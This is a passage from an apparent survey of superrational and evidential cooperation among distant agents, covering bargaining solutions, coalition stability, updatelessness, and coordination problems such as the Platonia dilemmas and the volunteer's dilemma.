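| Threat point (−3, 2) | 2.5 | 4.75 |

Transferable payoffs would make the threat even more effective. The coco value of this game is (1.5, 6.5), because its competitive part rewards the column player for being able to do so much damage.

Nash defended the threat point with further axioms. One is that taking strategies away from a player can't improve that player's result. Treutlein also proves that the Nash solution calculated from the threat point is a dependency equilibrium, so players could consistently believe in it.

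He nevertheless doubts that threats should count. A threat works only if the player could commit to carrying it out even if doing so harms them, which people often can't do credibly. He also thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse to give in to coercion, and expects threats to matter even less between players who never communicate. Still, he doesn't rule them out, because players who imagine a negotiation to find a focal point might also imagine the threats made in it.

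Using the threat point can also leave a player worse off than having no compromise, which is Treutlein's own objection to variance normalisation. Choosing a compromise based on threats would give the row player evidence that similar players are choosing it too, but even if everyone does, the row player gets 2.5 instead of 3.

Using the Nash equilibrium avoids this problem but can cause another when there are more than two players. Two of them may do better by cooperating with each other than under any compromise that also gives the third player their equilibrium payoff.

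## Who takes part, and what they know when the weights are fixed

A bargaining solution requires a list of players and a disagreement point. Players who never meet must choose both themselves, and their choices depend on what they know. A player who has learned that a compromise will leave them worse off may want to change the weights. One who thinks few others have different goals may see little point in compromising, and two players who can do better without a third may leave that player out.

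### Weights chosen before or after the news

Oesterheld imagines two players who will share control of a distant cake machine. Player 1 values a unit of strawberry cake at 2 and a unit of vanilla at 1, while player 2 has the reverse values. On day two, each player will receive two buttons and may press only one. The first button sends one unit of cake to the player who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other player. The machine makes only one flavour, and on day one neither player knows which. They can't communicate, but their decisions about superrationality are perfectly correlated.

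On day one the players' positions are symmetric, so equal weights are the natural choice. Suppose the machine then turns out to make vanilla. With equal weights, a unit of cake adds 2 to u* if player 2 eats it and 1 if player 1 does. Both players therefore send their cake to player 2, who gets 2.2 units, and player 1 gets nothing.

If they chose the weights on day two instead, they might give player 1's utility twice the weight of player 2's, as variance normalisation would. A unit of vanilla then adds the same amount to u* whoever eats it, so each player presses the button that sends the larger amount to the other. Any weight for player 1 between about 1.67 and 2.4 leads to the same choices. The table shows the results, assuming both flavours are equally likely. If the machine makes strawberry instead of vanilla, the two players' utilities are swapped.

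| | Player 1's utility if vanilla | Player 2's utility if vanilla | Each player's expected utility on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights reset on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights kept | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

On day one, both players do best by choosing equal weights and keeping them. They do worse if they learn the flavour and act on it, much as the players who heard the postal worker's prediction did worse. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to being updateless, even though each has a good chance of losing as a result.

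On day two, player 1 knows that the machine makes vanilla and that keeping the equal weights means getting nothing. Complying doesn't even give player 1 evidence that player 2 will help in return, because player 2 sends player 1 no cake under those weights. Player 1 would have gained if the machine had made strawberry, but it doesn't. Player 1 is in the same position as someone whom Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed tails. A binding commitment on day one would hold player 1 to the equal weights, but a player who never made one has to accept the more disputed argument that they should act as if they had.

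CLR describes a more everyday case, in which two brothers share a pizza and one is much hungrier. If they had agreed on a rule before knowing who would be hungrier, they might well have given the hungrier brother the larger share. But CLR doubts that people could make themselves follow such a rule after learning that it left them worse off.

It also questions whether there is a true original position to go back to. Even someone who has given the matter little thought usually has some idea whether their own goals would do well under an updateless compromise. If they commit because they expect to win, they have no reason to think that people who expect to lose will commit too.

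A small asymmetry in the cake machine's odds could matter. If the chance of strawberry is 60% and the chance of vanilla is 40%, both players still expect more from keeping equal weights than from resetting them, but player 1 expects 0.72 more and player 2 only 0.08 more. Player 2's advantage disappears when the chance of vanilla falls to 37.5%.

Oesterheld expects this problem to arise less often between distant civilisations. To learn that a compromise is a bad deal overall, a civilisation would need to know what decisions others face across the universe and how those decisions affect its goals. Weights that hinder its goals locally may further them elsewhere. If a discovery could shift the weights considerably, he would want players to become updateless before making it.

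### Uncertainty about the other players' goals

The two cake players know each other's tastes. Treutlein models players who don't by giving each of them a type, a combination of goals and available options. The types come from a prior probability distribution that all the players share. Each player learns only their own type and uses it to update their beliefs about the others. Let p(s | t) be the probability that a player of type t assigns to any given other player having type s.

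Treutlein assumes that everyone's utility decomposes into local utilities, that what one player contributes to another depends only on their types, and that players of the same type act alike. Suppose that under a compromise each player of type s contributes Gₛ more to type t than they otherwise would, while each player of type t contributes L less to their own type. With n players, type t does at least as well as without the compromise if

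(n − 1) Σ p(s | t) Gₛ ≥ L + (n − 1) p(t | t) L,

where the sum runs over all the types except t. The left side is the help a player expects from people with other goals. On the right, the first L is the player's own sacrifice. The rest is what the player expects to lose because others of the same type are compromising too. In a very large group the player's own sacrifice hardly counts, and the condition becomes

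Σ p(s | t) Gₛ ≥ p(t | t) L.

(The summary in Treutlein's paper prints the left side of this inequality with the wrong sign.)

In the earlier example, players could do something worth 2 to each of two goals or something worth 3 to their own, so G is 2 and L is 1. In a very large group, helping is worthwhile if a player thinks at least a third of the others hold the other goal.

A player who is certain that everyone shares their goal has nobody to trade with. Players can still trade when a goal is rare, if everyone agrees on how rare it is. In one of Treutlein's examples, all players think that three-quarters of the others are of type 1 and a quarter are of type 2. A weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution raises type 1's expected utility from 0.75 to about 0.92 and type 2's from 0.25 to about 0.39. The gains shrink when each type thinks it is more common than the other type thinks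 it is. Such disagreements can arise because each player's own type gives them some evidence about what other players are like.

### How fast the gains shrink

In Treutlein's main examples, two types are equally common overall, but each player thinks that any other player has the opposite type with probability q, at most 50%. All players have the same budget to divide between the two goals. Since the types' positions are symmetric, the Nash bargaining solution is the common split that gives every player the highest expected utility.

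Suppose first that spending x on a goal produces √x units of utility. If everyone has a budget of 1 and spends x of it on the other type's goal, each player's expected utility is proportional to

(1 − q)√(1 − x) + q√x.

This is highest when x = q²/((1 − q)² + q²). With logarithmic returns, players instead spend a share q of their budget on the other goal if the budget is large enough. The table compares the two cases using Treutlein's formulas, with a budget of a billion units for the logarithmic case. Each gain is a percentage of what a player would expect without a compromise.

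| Belief in the other type (q) | Share spent on the other goal, square root | Gain, square root | Share spent on the other goal, logarithm | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, the gain shrinks for two reasons as q falls. Each player produces less utility for the other type, about 0.71 units when q is 50% but only about 0.11 when q is 10%. Players also expect fewer of the others to be of the type that would help them. When q is small, both the amount of help and the expected number of helpers are roughly proportional to q, so the gain is roughly proportional to q². Treutlein credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who called it a "double decrease".

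Logarithmic returns weaken the first effect. Spending 100 million units instead of a billion still produces eight-ninths as much utility, so players with large budgets can cut their spending on the other goal and still help it almost as much. The gain then falls roughly in proportion to q. But it also depends on the size of the budget, and with only 100 units, the gain at a q of 10% is about 3.3%.

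These calculations assume that the players share a prior, which Treutlein considers unrealistic. Without a shared prior, a player would find it harder to judge whether a compromise benefits the others, and Treutlein thinks the gains could shrink further or the analysis could fail altogether.

### Correlation with people who want something else

A player may also doubt that the others reason superrationally. In a large group, doubting every type equally doesn't change whether the expected help exceeds the expected loss. If only half of each type are superrational, for example, both halve. But if the player mainly doubts that those with other goals are superrational, the expected help shrinks by more than the expected loss.

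Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* derives a condition for trade that takes this into account. For example, there might be two large groups of equal size, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Where the paperclip group lives, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Where the staple group lives, both cost $6. A player who joins the compromise then considers each other member of their own group 20 percentage points more likely to join, and each member of the other group 10 points more likely.

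If either group can vary how much it gives, an agreement that benefits both exists whenever the product of four numbers, two for each group, is greater than 1. The first number for each group is its correlation with the other group divided by its correlation with itself, which here is 0.5 for both. The second is how much the group can benefit the other per unit of its own loss. The first group can make six staples for each paperclip it gives up, and the second can make one paperclip for each staple it gives up. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so trade is possible. For example, the second group could make 2.5 paperclips for every paperclip the first gives up.

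If joining instead made members of a player's own group 25 points more likely to join, the product would be 0.96 and no agreement would benefit both. Group sizes don't affect whether such an agreement exists, as long as everyone knows them, because each member of a smaller group can give more to make up for the difference in numbers.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the choices of people with different goals are correlated enough to support evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a newer name for the cooperation between distant civilisations that Oesterheld proposed. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. In Finnveden's condition, this would make both correlation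 ratios small, so only very large differences in what the groups can do for each other would justify a trade.

Oesterheld is more optimistic. He argues that a decision theory tells people how to pursue their goals, not which goals to have, so people with very different goals can use the same one. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik both think that decisions should take more than causal effects into account, yet their values differ considerably. Oesterheld accepts that values and ways of deciding may be correlated in practice, but thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to make superrationality much less relevant. His argument shows that people with different goals can reason alike, but Finnveden's condition depends on how much less alike they reason than people who share a goal, and nobody has measured that.

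### Helping those who can't help back

In most of the games so far, players help people who could also help them. Oesterheld shows that superrational cooperation doesn't require this. In his donation ladder, many participants form a line without knowing their places in it. Replying C gives $5 to the next person in line, while replying D gives $2 to the participant who replies. Nobody can repay the person who helped them, even if the game is repeated, because participants can only help those further down the line.

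A player's choice is still evidence about the person just ahead of them. With 100 perfectly correlated players, each expects $2 if all defect and $4.95 if all cooperate, since there is a 99% chance that someone is ahead of them. If the correlation is imperfect, cooperating is better when it raises the probability that the person ahead cooperates by at least about 40 percentage points.

Now suppose the players know their places. The first player has nobody ahead to help them, so they defect. The second player can predict this and has no reason to cooperate either. The third can predict what the second will do, and so on, until everyone has defected and received $2. Similar reasoning leads players to defect throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they know which round is the last.

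Oesterheld suggests that players far down the line might escape the argument by not thinking about the first player. The 42nd player is in almost the same situation as the 41st and could assume that they will choose alike. This works only if the 41st player also ignores the argument, and a careful reasoner may be unable to ignore it after thinking of it. Players who are updateless from the start would all cooperate, but the first would give up $2 and get nothing, like the player whose cake machine makes the wrong flavour.

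Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to civilisations that differ in power. An advanced civilisation might come across a primitive one that it could easily destroy for its resources. The primitive civilisation can't retaliate or return a favour, but the advanced one may be at the mercy of a third that it has never met. If it doesn't know where it ranks, sparing the weaker civilisation is evidence that stronger ones will spare it. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would not have this reason to spare others. Oesterheld points out that civilisations might therefore want to conceal their power, since if all of them displayed it, the strongest would learn that it had nothing to fear.

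### Whom the players can leave out

Even if beneficiaries needn't be able to return the favour, a compromise can't usefully include everyone. Oesterheld notes that players can't benefit people elsewhere who care only about their own surroundings, and that others must be able to work out at least roughly what a potential beneficiary wants. The compromise must also be able to make that person better off than they would be without it.

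He thinks the players can safely exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally at all. Every superrational player knows that this rule won't exclude them, so none of them has a reason to respond with a rule that harms the others. Stricter limits are risky because a player who looks for a rule that happens to exclude inconvenient superrational cooperators has evidence that others are looking for rules that would exclude that player.

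CLR nevertheless recommends that people mostly limit themselves to value systems they know well. Adding another value system doesn't increase the total help each member receives, because every member must then divide their attention among more goals. Working out how best to serve three value systems also takes much less effort than doing it for three hundred. And if people on Earth help the value systems they understand, that is evidence that civilisations with entirely alien values will do the same.

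This advice is compatible with Oesterheld's warning if people follow it because they know too little to help the others effectively. That reason applies to everyone, whatever their goals. It would be superrationalizing for people to use ignorance as an excuse for leaving out a group they understand well but whose goals would take a lot of resources to serve.

### Coalitions that do better alone

Some players might have a reason other than ignorance to leave others out. A coalition is any group of players who cooperate, and the grand coalition contains every player. An outcome is coalitionally stable if no coalition can give each of its members more by acting on its own. The core is the set of all feasible outcomes that are coalitionally stable.

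The Nash bargaining solution isn't always in the core. In one of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 can help each other a lot. They can also help player 3, who can do very little for them.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution for all three | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |

The bargaining solution gives player 3 the largest gain, so players 1 and 2 would rather cooperate without player 3. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in the core. Treutlein thinks that superrational players could well choose to cooperate in a smaller group if they gained more that way, and that they would then also have to work out which group to join.

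Whether the core contains any outcomes depends on what coalitions expect from outsiders. Treutlein proves that it always contains at least one if everyone's utility decomposes into local utilities and coalitions are pessimistic enough. It is enough for them to assume, without expecting threats, that each outsider will do the least for each coalition member that the outsider would do under any Pareto optimal plan for the outsider alone or for a group the outsider might join.

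The proof uses a theorem that the economist Herbert Scarf published in 1967. Its main step is easiest to follow with three players:

1. Suppose there is a list of three payoffs such that any two players could secure the payoffs listed for them by cooperating with each other.
2. Let all three players divide their efforts equally between what they would do in each of their two possible pairs. Because utilities decompose, their contributions simply add up.
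3. Player 1 then gets half of what they would receive from cooperating with player 2, half of what they would receive from cooperating with player 3, and half of what players 2 and 3 would contribute to player 1 while cooperating with each other.
4. Each of player 1's pairs was counting on some minimum contribution from the player outside it. Players 2 and 3 contribute at least this minimum even while cooperating with each other, so player 1 gets at least the payoff on the list. The same is true of the other two players.

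The three players together can therefore match whatever the pairs could secure. The same argument works for larger groups and other overlapping coalitions, as Scarf's theorem requires.

The fourth step can fail if coalitions instead expect outsiders to play their Nash equilibrium actions. Two players who start cooperating may do less for a third than they did while pursuing their own goals. Treutlein gives an example in which player 3 benefits from whatever players 1 and 2 do for their separate goals, but not from a goal that those two share:

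| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| A compromise among all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Players 1 and 2 pursue their shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |

If player 3 expects the others to keep playing their equilibrium actions, player 3 won't accept less than 15. But any outcome that gives player 3 this much leaves players 1 and 2 with at most about 12.7 between them, and they can both do better by leaving player 3 out. The core is therefore empty, even though everyone's utility decomposes. Under the more pessimistic assumption, player 3 can count on only 5, and (8, 8, 5) is in the core.

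Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. He suggests instead using the best payoff each player could reach under the pessimistic assumption. Every outcome in the core gives each player at least that much, so the players no longer have to choose between a stable outcome and one that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. But the Nash bargaining solution can still be unstable, contrary to what he suggests. In the first three-player example, the new disagreement point is still (3, 3, 3), so the solution is still the one players 1 and 2 would reject.

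Finnveden describes a similar conflict in a game with three buttons, in which players can also send each other money:

- Player i's button costs i and k $1 each and gives j $3.
- Player j's button costs j and k $1 each and gives i $3.
- Player k's button costs k $1 and gives i and j $1 each.

If only i and j press, they gain $2 each and k loses $2. To prefer a three-way agreement, i and j would need at least $2 each, and k would need at least $0 to prefer it to no cooperation. That requires $4, but pressing all three buttons produces a total gain of only $3.

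Finnveden thinks the most likely result is that i and j cooperate at k's expense. Player i's choice to leave k out is evidence that j will do the same, which is all the evidence i needs. Player k might also press to reduce its loss. If k did so and i and j each sent 75 cents back to k, k would lose $1.50 instead of $2, and i and j would gain $2.25 each. But k would need a reason to think that pressing made those payments more likely, and Finnveden isn't sure that k has one.

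Players who had to choose a plan before learning which of the three positions they would hold would have no such conflict. With an equal chance of each position, they would each expect $1 if everyone pressed and about 67 cents if only i and j did. They would therefore plan for all three to press. Without payments from the others, whoever turned out to be k would then lose $3.

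## When the compromise does not say who should act

Player k in Finnveden's game had good reason to object to its part in the plan. Players can also fail because they don't know which part is theirs, even when nobody objects to any part. If one player should do a job and it doesn't matter which, u* gives the same value to every plan in which exactly one does it. Players who reason alike may then all do the job, or all leave it to someone else.

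### Two senses of "coordination problem"

Oesterheld calls a game a coordination problem if at least one player's utility function doesn't decompose into local utilities. One of his examples is a player who wants some civilisation to settle the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't value a second proof. A civilisation's proof benefits this player only if no other civilisation produces one.

Average utilitarians, who judge the world by its average happiness, are another example. Suppose a civilisation can create 100 people with a happiness of 6 each, and the only other people in the universe are 100 people far away. If those people have a happiness of 4 each, the newcomers raise the average from 4 to 5. If they have a happiness of 8 each, the newcomers lower it from 8 to 7. A total utilitarian would count the newcomers as a gain of 600 in both cases.

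One such utility function with a positive weight is usually enough to stop u* from decomposing. For example, suppose two civilisations can each either prove a theorem or do other work that adds 6 to u*. Only one player cares about the theorem, and the first proof adds 10 to u*.

| Civilisations working on the proof | Value of other work | Value of the proof | u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 12 |
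| One | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Both | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each civilisation should work on the proof only if the other doesn't. If the proof added less than 6, neither should work on it whatever the other did, so the failure to decompose would do no harm. Two players' interests can also cancel out, though only by coincidence. If one wants the two civilisations' art to be alike and another, with equal weight, wants just as much for it to differ, their weighted sum is always the same.

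Oesterheld suspects that most people who care about distant civilisations have utility functions that mostly decompose. They face a coordination problem if their compromise includes even one player whose utility function doesn't decompose. They could leave that player out, but doing so would be evidence that others are leaving them out for similar reasons.

Game theorists more often use "coordination problem" for a game with several equilibria in which the players want to reach the same one. Two drivers who meet on a road can both keep left or both keep right, and they crash if they choose differently. Players may still disagree about which equilibrium is best. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues study "mixed-motive coordination problems", in which several outcomes could count as cooperative and the players rank them differently.

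Oesterheld acknowledges that his definition differs somewhat from the standard ones. It includes Hofstadter's version of the prisoner's dilemma because the payoffs don't decompose, even though the game has only one Nash equilibrium. It also includes the drivers' game, which has two equilibria in which each driver would lose by switching sides. This would be impossible if the drivers' utilities decomposed, because the same side of the road would then be best for each driver whatever the other did.

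### Exactly five telegrams

Oesterheld's main example, Platonia five, is based on one of Hofstadter's puzzles. An oil trillionaire named S. N. Platonia writes to twenty people, who may each reply by telegram. If exactly five reply, each of those five gets $1 billion. Otherwise nobody gets anything. The twenty can't communicate, and the winners may not share the money. A reply can win the prize and costs nothing, so under causal decision theory, each person should send one. But if all twenty reply, nobody wins.

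The players' positions are identical, so equal weights are the natural choice. The compromise utility function u* is then the total prize money, which is $5 billion if exactly five people send a telegram and zero otherwise. There are 15,504 ways to choose five people out of twenty, and u* is equally high for all of them. The players already knew that five of them should send a telegram, and maximising u* doesn't determine which five, even if the players are perfectly correlated.

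Oesterheld therefore goes back to Hofstadter's method and looks for the best strategy that everyone could share. If they all reply or all stay silent, they win nothing, so they need a mixed strategy. If each player replies with probability p, the chance of exactly five replies is

15,504 × p⁵(1 − p)¹⁵.

A higher p makes it more likely that a given five people reply but less likely that the other fifteen stay silent. The two effects balance when 5/p = 15/(1 − p), which gives p = 1/4. The players then win about 20% of the time, and each has about a 5% chance of getting $1 billion. Too few people reply about 41% of the time, and too many about 38%.

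The players' random draws have to be independent, even though their choices of p can be perfectly correlated. If twenty exact copies "randomised" by following the same train of thought, they would all get the same result. Instead, each could toss two real coins and reply only if both landed heads.

The players don't have to agree on p exactly. If they all used 20% or 30% instead of 25%, they would still win about 17% or 18% of the time. But a plan for five particular people to reply could easily fail if two players had slightly different ideas about who those five were.

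The best probability is always the number of replies needed divided by the number of players, but the chance of success varies a lot:

| Replies needed from 20 players | Best common probability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 38% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 18% |
| 19 | 95% | 38% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

The first row is Hofstadter's original Platonia dilemma, in which a player wins $1 billion by being the only one to reply. He suggested that each player roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular side comes up. If the die has one side per player, the chance that exactly one player replies falls slightly as the group grows, but never below 1/e, or just under 37%.

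Many people objected to this plan because a player who rolls badly and stays silent has no chance of winning, and so might as well reply anyway. If the other nineteen stick to the plan, a player who ignores a bad roll has a 38% chance of being the only sender. Hofstadter answered that someone who would ignore the die never really decided to follow it. For people who don't trust their willpower, he imagined a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result.

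The players' similarity also gives them less reason to ignore the die. If everyone who rolled badly reasoned the same way and replied anyway, all twenty would reply and nobody would win. But a player who is only weakly correlated with the rest could still be tempted to reply. An updateless player would stay silent after a bad roll, because following the die was the best plan before the roll.

Larger groups are less likely to get the exact number of replies they need. If 500 out of 2,000 players had to reply, the best common probability would still be 25%, but exactly 500 would reply only about 2% of the time. Between 460 and 540 would reply more than 95% of the time. Very large groups, such as the civilisations that interest Oesterheld, can therefore rely on independent randomising when a task needs about a quarter of them, but not when it needs an exact number.

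### Leaving it to someone else

Everyone wants to act in the Platonia dilemmas, but Oesterheld observes that many coordination problems involve diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone would rather leave the work to others. He imagines a country of superrational citizens on election day. Voting takes time, and one vote seems unlikely to matter, but if most of them stay at home, a minority that doesn't reason as they do could win. Enough citizens need to vote to prevent this, but u* doesn't determine which ones. He suggests that each of them vote with a probability that depends on the burden of voting and the harm the minority would do.

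The volunteer's dilemma is a simpler game of this kind. Suppose that ten players each get 10 if at least one of them acts, and that each player who acts loses 1. If k ≥ 1 players act, the total payoff is 100 − k, which is highest, at 99, when exactly one player acts. Ten plans achieve this total, one for each possible volunteer.

All ten plans are Nash equilibria. If everyone knows who the volunteer is, that player gets 9 by acting and 0 by not acting, so they have a selfish reason to act. The others have no reason to join in. The players can follow such a plan without superrationality or a promise, but they have to know who the volunteer is.

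If nothing distinguishes them, they can all act with the same probability, p. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, acting and not acting must give a player the same expected payoff. Acting guarantees 9. Not acting gives 10 unless all nine others also fail to act, so

9 = 10 × (1 − (1 − p)⁹).

This gives p ≈ 0.23 and an expected payoff of 9.00. Superrational players instead choose the p that gives everyone the highest expected payoff,

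10 × (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰) − p,

which is highest when (1 − p)⁹ = 0.01, or p ≈ 0.40.

| Plan | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium | 23% | 7.7% | 9.00 |
| Superrational optimum | 40% | 0.6% | 9.54 |
| Everyone acts | 100% | 0% | 9.00 |
| One volunteer chosen at random | 10% | 0% | 9.90 |

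Superrational players do better than players at the symmetric equilibrium, mainly because they leave the job undone less often. But on average four of them act, though one would be enough. If they could choose one volunteer at random, each would gain another 0.36.

The difference shrinks in larger groups. With 100 players, the superrational optimum is for each to act with a probability of about 6.7%, which gives an expected payoff of about 9.92, compared with 9.99 if they chose one volunteer at random. At the symmetric Nash equilibrium, players still expect only 9, and the chance that nobody acts rises to nearly 10%.

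Players who can divide the job don't need to choose one person to do it. If each of the ten did a tenth of the work, lowering their own payoff by 0.1, they would all get 9.90. The difficulty arises because the action is all or nothing, like sending a telegram or finding a first proof.

Even when u* doesn't determine who should act, the volunteer can use it to decide what to do next. Oesterheld imagines that the laws of physics allow some hard-to-find way of "reprogramming" parts of the multiverse. The method draws on a limited common resource, so one civilisation can use it as fully as many could. It would be bad if nobody looked for the method, and also if everyone spent all their resources on looking, so each civilisation should decide at random whether to join the search. Whoever finds the method can then use u* to decide how to apply it, but may be tempted to stop compromising, which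 is another reason for players to be updateless.

### Why the best common strategy is stable

If every player adopts u*, their original game becomes a common-payoff game, in which each outcome gives all players the same payoff. Their goals no longer conflict, but they may still fail to reach the best outcome.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved that in any common-payoff game, the best strategy for identically placed players to share is a Nash equilibrium. The proof supposes that it isn't and derives a contradiction:

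1. Suppose everyone follows the best common strategy, but one player could raise the common payoff by switching to some action a.
2. Let all the players move a tiny amount of probability, ε, to a.
3. The chance that this changes exactly one player's action is roughly proportional to ε. The chance that it changes two or more is roughly proportional to ε², which is much smaller.
4. If exactly one action changes, the expected payoff rises, by step 1. For small enough ε, this outweighs any harm from several players switching at once.
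5. The new common strategy is therefore better than the best one, which is impossible.

In the volunteer's dilemma, when everyone acts with probability 0.40, the chance that none of the other nine act is 1%. The expected gain to the group from acting is therefore 1 (1% of 100), which equals the payoff a volunteer gives up, so a player who maximises u* is indifferent. A player who counts only their own payoff would give up 1 for an expected gain of 0.1. The superrational optimum is thus an equilibrium of the game with common payoffs but not of the original game. Likewise, in Platonia five, if the others each reply with probability 1/4, a player who wants the group to win has the same 20% chance of success whether or not they reply.

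However, the theorem only establishes that no player can improve the result alone. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another to work. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they both go to the same place. If both must use the same strategy, the best is to toss a coin, for an expected payoff of 1.5. If one taxi tosses a coin, the other can't change that expectation. But if one taxi chose home 60% of the time and the other 40%, the expected payoff would be 1.52, and they could keep increasing this difference until they always went to different places and got 2.

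They would first have to know which taxi should favour home. If they reason identically from the same information, any argument for one taxi to favour home applies equally to the other. They can agree that different roles would be better and still have no way to decide which taxi takes which role.

Emmons and colleagues proved that this kind of instability is general. Except in certain degenerate games, where the players' randomising doesn't really matter, two or more players can always improve on a mixed common optimum by making small, different changes to their strategies. No such small changes help if the common optimum involves no randomising. They also generated random symmetric games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best common strategy they found was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

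Sometimes identical players should not attempt the best joint plan. In another example from the same paper, ten robots get 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. If they randomise between b and c, their best option is for each to choose b with probability 1/10, which produces the right combination only about 39% of the time. They should all choose a unless the right combination of b and c would give them at least 2.6 times as much.

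### Regan's two buttons

Players can also miss the best outcome when they should all do the same thing. The philosopher Donald Regan made this point about utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). In his example, two agents called Whiff and Poof can each push a button or not. The numbers measure how good the outcome is for everyone:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
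| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Not pushing is then the best choice for each, given that the other isn't pushing, so both satisfy a theory that requires people to produce the best consequences they can, given what others do. Yet the outcome is worth 6 when it could have been 10. Regan concluded that everyone can satisfy such a theory without producing the best results they could achieve together.

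His argument applies to u* if each player maximises u* individually, taking the others' actions as given. Under Oesterheld's rule, players avoid the problem by first finding the best joint plan and then carrying out their own parts, so both push. But the rule can do harm if only Whiff follows it, because the outcome is then worth 0 instead of the 6 they would get if neither pushed. Pushing has the higher expected value only if the other player is more than 37.5% likely to push.

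Regan's solution was to have people cooperate with whoever else is willing to cooperate and carry out the best joint plan, given how the non-cooperators behave. The cooperators therefore have to identify one another, but superrational players can't check who is cooperating and have to infer it from their own reasoning.

Standard game theory has a related gap. It can't explain why players with common interests choose the outcome that is best for all of them, as Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. In Regan's example, both outcomes in which the agents match are Nash equilibria. In theories of team reasoning, each player instead asks what "we" should do and then does their part, much as in Oesterheld's rule.

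Hofstadter's method also gives the right answer here. If both agents push with probability p, the expected value is 10p² + 6(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1. Whiff and Poof only need to make the same choice, which their similarity helps them do. In the Platonia dilemmas, players need to make different choices, and similarity doesn't help them decide who should do what.

Matching is also harder if the options are equally good. In a third version of the taxi game, each group of passengers is so large that it needs both taxis. The common payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place, whether home or work, and 0 otherwise. If the taxis treat the two destinations as interchangeable, each can only toss a coin, and they will match half the time. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a similar case, a version of rock-paper-scissors for any number of players.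 The only combination of strategies that respects all the game's symmetries is for everyone to choose each action with equal probability.

### Straight frontiers

Players may not know what to do even if everyone's utility decomposes, because several sets of actions can lead to the same outcome. Treutlein gives an example in which two players each choose how to divide 1 unit of utility between them. Each can also give one player more than 1 if the other loses the excess. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the Nash bargaining solution is (1, 1).

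The players can reach (1, 1) in many ways. They can both keep their whole unit, both give it away, or both split it equally. But if they aim for the same solution in different ways, they may miss it:

| Player 1's contribution | Player 2's contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
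| (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, −0.5) |

In the last row, player 2 ends up below the disagreement point, although each player's contribution would have led to (1, 1) if the other had matched it.

The total is still 2 in every row. More generally, Treutlein proves that when utilities decompose and the players choose their parts from different plans for the same Pareto optimal outcome, the result is still Pareto optimal, though the players may share the gains unfairly. Every part of every such plan has the highest local value under the same weights, so any combination of parts also has the highest u*. In Platonia five, by contrast, combining parts of different five-person plans can produce three replies or eight, in which case nobody wins.

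The ambiguity arises because both players' frontiers (the best combinations of utilities that each can produce) are straight lines with the same slope. If each player gives the other one more unit, neither player's total utility changes. Treutlein proves that only one set of contributions is possible if the set of utilities the players can achieve together is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no straight stretches. This condition holds for Alice and Bob because Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so each has only one possible part in their Nash bargaining solution.

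Treutlein thinks this ambiguity would rarely arise in practice, because it requires two players' frontiers to have straight stretches with exactly the same slope. A frontier can have only countably many straight stretches, so he considers an exact match very unlikely, though he hasn't worked the argument out formally. He adds that one set of contributions may be simpler than the rest, such as the equal split in his example.

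The argument is convincing if the slopes are unrelated, but they may have a common cause. In the cake case, when a vanilla cake moves from player 1 to player 3, player 1 loses two units and player 3 gains one, whoever sends it. The slopes match because the senders have the same kind of cake, and they would also match if the players sent money. Ties like these could therefore be common among players who have the same kind of resource, if its value doesn't diminish.

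Diminishing returns don't always remove the ambiguity. For Alice and Bob, the returns diminish separately for each person's spending. Suppose Bob's utility were instead √(2x), where x is the total that both of them spend on his goal. It would then no longer decompose. With weights of 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob, u* would be highest when x was 2, but it would be the same however they divided that spending between them.

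## Choosing the actor by labels, conventions and shared signals

Players who reason identically can still act differently if they apply the same rule to different information, such as different numbers on the letters they receive.

### Numbered letters

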